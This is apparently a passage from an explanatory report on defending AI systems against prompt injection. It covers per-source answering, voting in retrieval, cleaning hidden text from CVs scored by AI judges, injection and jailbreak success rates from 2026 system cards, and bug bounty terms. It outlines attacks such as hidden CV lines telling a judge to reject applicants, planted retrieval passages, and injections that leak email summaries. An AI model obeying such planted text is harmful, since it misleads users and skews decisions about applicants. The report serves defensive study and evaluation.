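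CaMeL nevertheless did best in Chang and colleagues' test of attacks on content, where only one of 40 succeeded. That doesn't show it can protect a summary, because the category also includes changes to the details of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, and CaMeL can check those. The agent also completed only 27.5% of its users' tasks with CaMeL, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent didn't finish the summary.

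### Answering from each source separately

When a model reads 20 product reviews together, an instruction in one can affect how it treats the other 19. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a "map-reduce" pattern, in which a separate model reads each review and returns only the answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the reviewer found the product good value. Ordinary software then combines the results.

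This limits how much any one source can do. If each of the 20 reviews produces a rating from 1 to 5, a single malicious review can move the average by at most 0.2. The attacker can't lower a rival's rating without also reviewing the rival.

A RAG system can work in the same way, by answering the question once from each passage and taking the most common answer. An instruction in one passage then can't make the model ignore the others. Voting helps less when few sources are correct. If only one of five retrieved passages is correct, as Zhang and colleagues usually found, one planted passage would produce a tie, and two would win. The system could decline to answer in a tie, which is better than giving a false answer, but some attackers want to stop it from answering.

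The method also makes some ordinary questions harder to answer, such as those that depend on combining facts from two documents, because no single run has both.

### Protecting an AI judge

Having the judge read each CV separately protects applicants from text hidden in other people's CVs. For example, a hidden line telling the judge to reject everyone who worked for a certain company has no effect on the other applicants. But hidden text can still raise the score of the CV that contains it, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge.

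An employer or conference can remove much hidden text by turning each page into an image and having software read the image. This removes white text, as it did in Keuper's tests, and stops altered fonts from working.

Cleaning doesn't affect visible text, so confident or AI-polished wording still raises the score. A stricter approach is to have a model reduce each CV to fixed fields, such as years of experience, and have software calculate the score from those. Fields that accept only numbers keep instructions from reaching the scoring software, but the numbers may still be false. The model could quote the passage that supports each entry so that a person can check it.

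Human checks are most useful near the cut-off, where one point can change the decision. An employer who interviews everyone scoring 8 or higher could have a person mark every application that scored exactly 8 and a random sample of the rest. That person should mark each application before seeing the AI's score, because the score might influence their judgement.

Having people approve an agent's actions is a different and less reliable human check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even someone who carefully checks an email's recipient before approving it may not compare the summary in the email with its source.

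### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, reports separate assessments of harmful requests and prompt injection. The model's largest gains in safety as an agent were in resisting injections. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that the card also reports a remaining weakness to harmful requests presented as fiction or role-play. A model can therefore get much better at resisting injections while some old jailbreak techniques still work on it.

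The main injection test for Opus 5 had 28 scenarios in which the model wrote code, used tools or operated a computer screen. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the test used 1,130 attacks and that Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the results of a separate browser test from the same system card.

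OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the model's resistance as 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones.

For jailbreaks, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has independent figures for newer models. It measures the chance that one attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded:

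| Model | Attack | Test conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 28 scenarios, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 28 scenarios, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | OpenAI's figures | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | OpenAI's figures | 2.87% |
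| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak, chemical weapons | One attempt | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak, biological weapons | One attempt | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreak, chemical weapons | One attempt | 5.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreak, biological weapons | One attempt | 6.2% |

The tests used different attacks and different definitions of success, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. OpenAI's two rows do suggest that outside content is the harder problem for GPT-6 Sol.

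The number of attempts matters a great deal, since an attacker can send many emails. Opus 5's rate rose tenfold between one attempt and 15. The type of task can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

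None of these figures measures how much injected text changes a score, a ranking or an answer. A company that wants to use one of these models as a judge would have to measure that with paired tests on its own documents.

### Which flaws companies pay people to report

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws, so their rules show which failures a company considers its responsibility to fix. Companies revise these rules often, and the versions described here date from 2023 to 2025.

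In October 2025, Google opened a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in its AI products. It covered injections that harm a user, for example by sending a summary of their email to an attacker or unlocking their front door. Google asked people to report offensive or otherwise objectionable output through the product's feedback button instead.

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its general bug bounty programme in 2023 because, it said, model safety problems aren't separate bugs that a developer can simply fix. In 2025 it made an exception, offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten test questions about biological and chemical hazards. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for universal jailbreaks that got past its filters for weapons-related requests.

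Under these terms, Google treated a harmful injection as a security flaw in its own product, while OpenAI and Anthropic paid for jailbreaks mainly where the forbidden content could help someone cause mass harm. A one-off biased recommendation did not clearly qualify under any of the schemes. Google and Microsoft penalise websites that manipulate AI answers in search, holding the site's owner responsible. An employer whose AI judge gives a skewed score can't rely on bounty hunters to find the problem and has to look for it itself.
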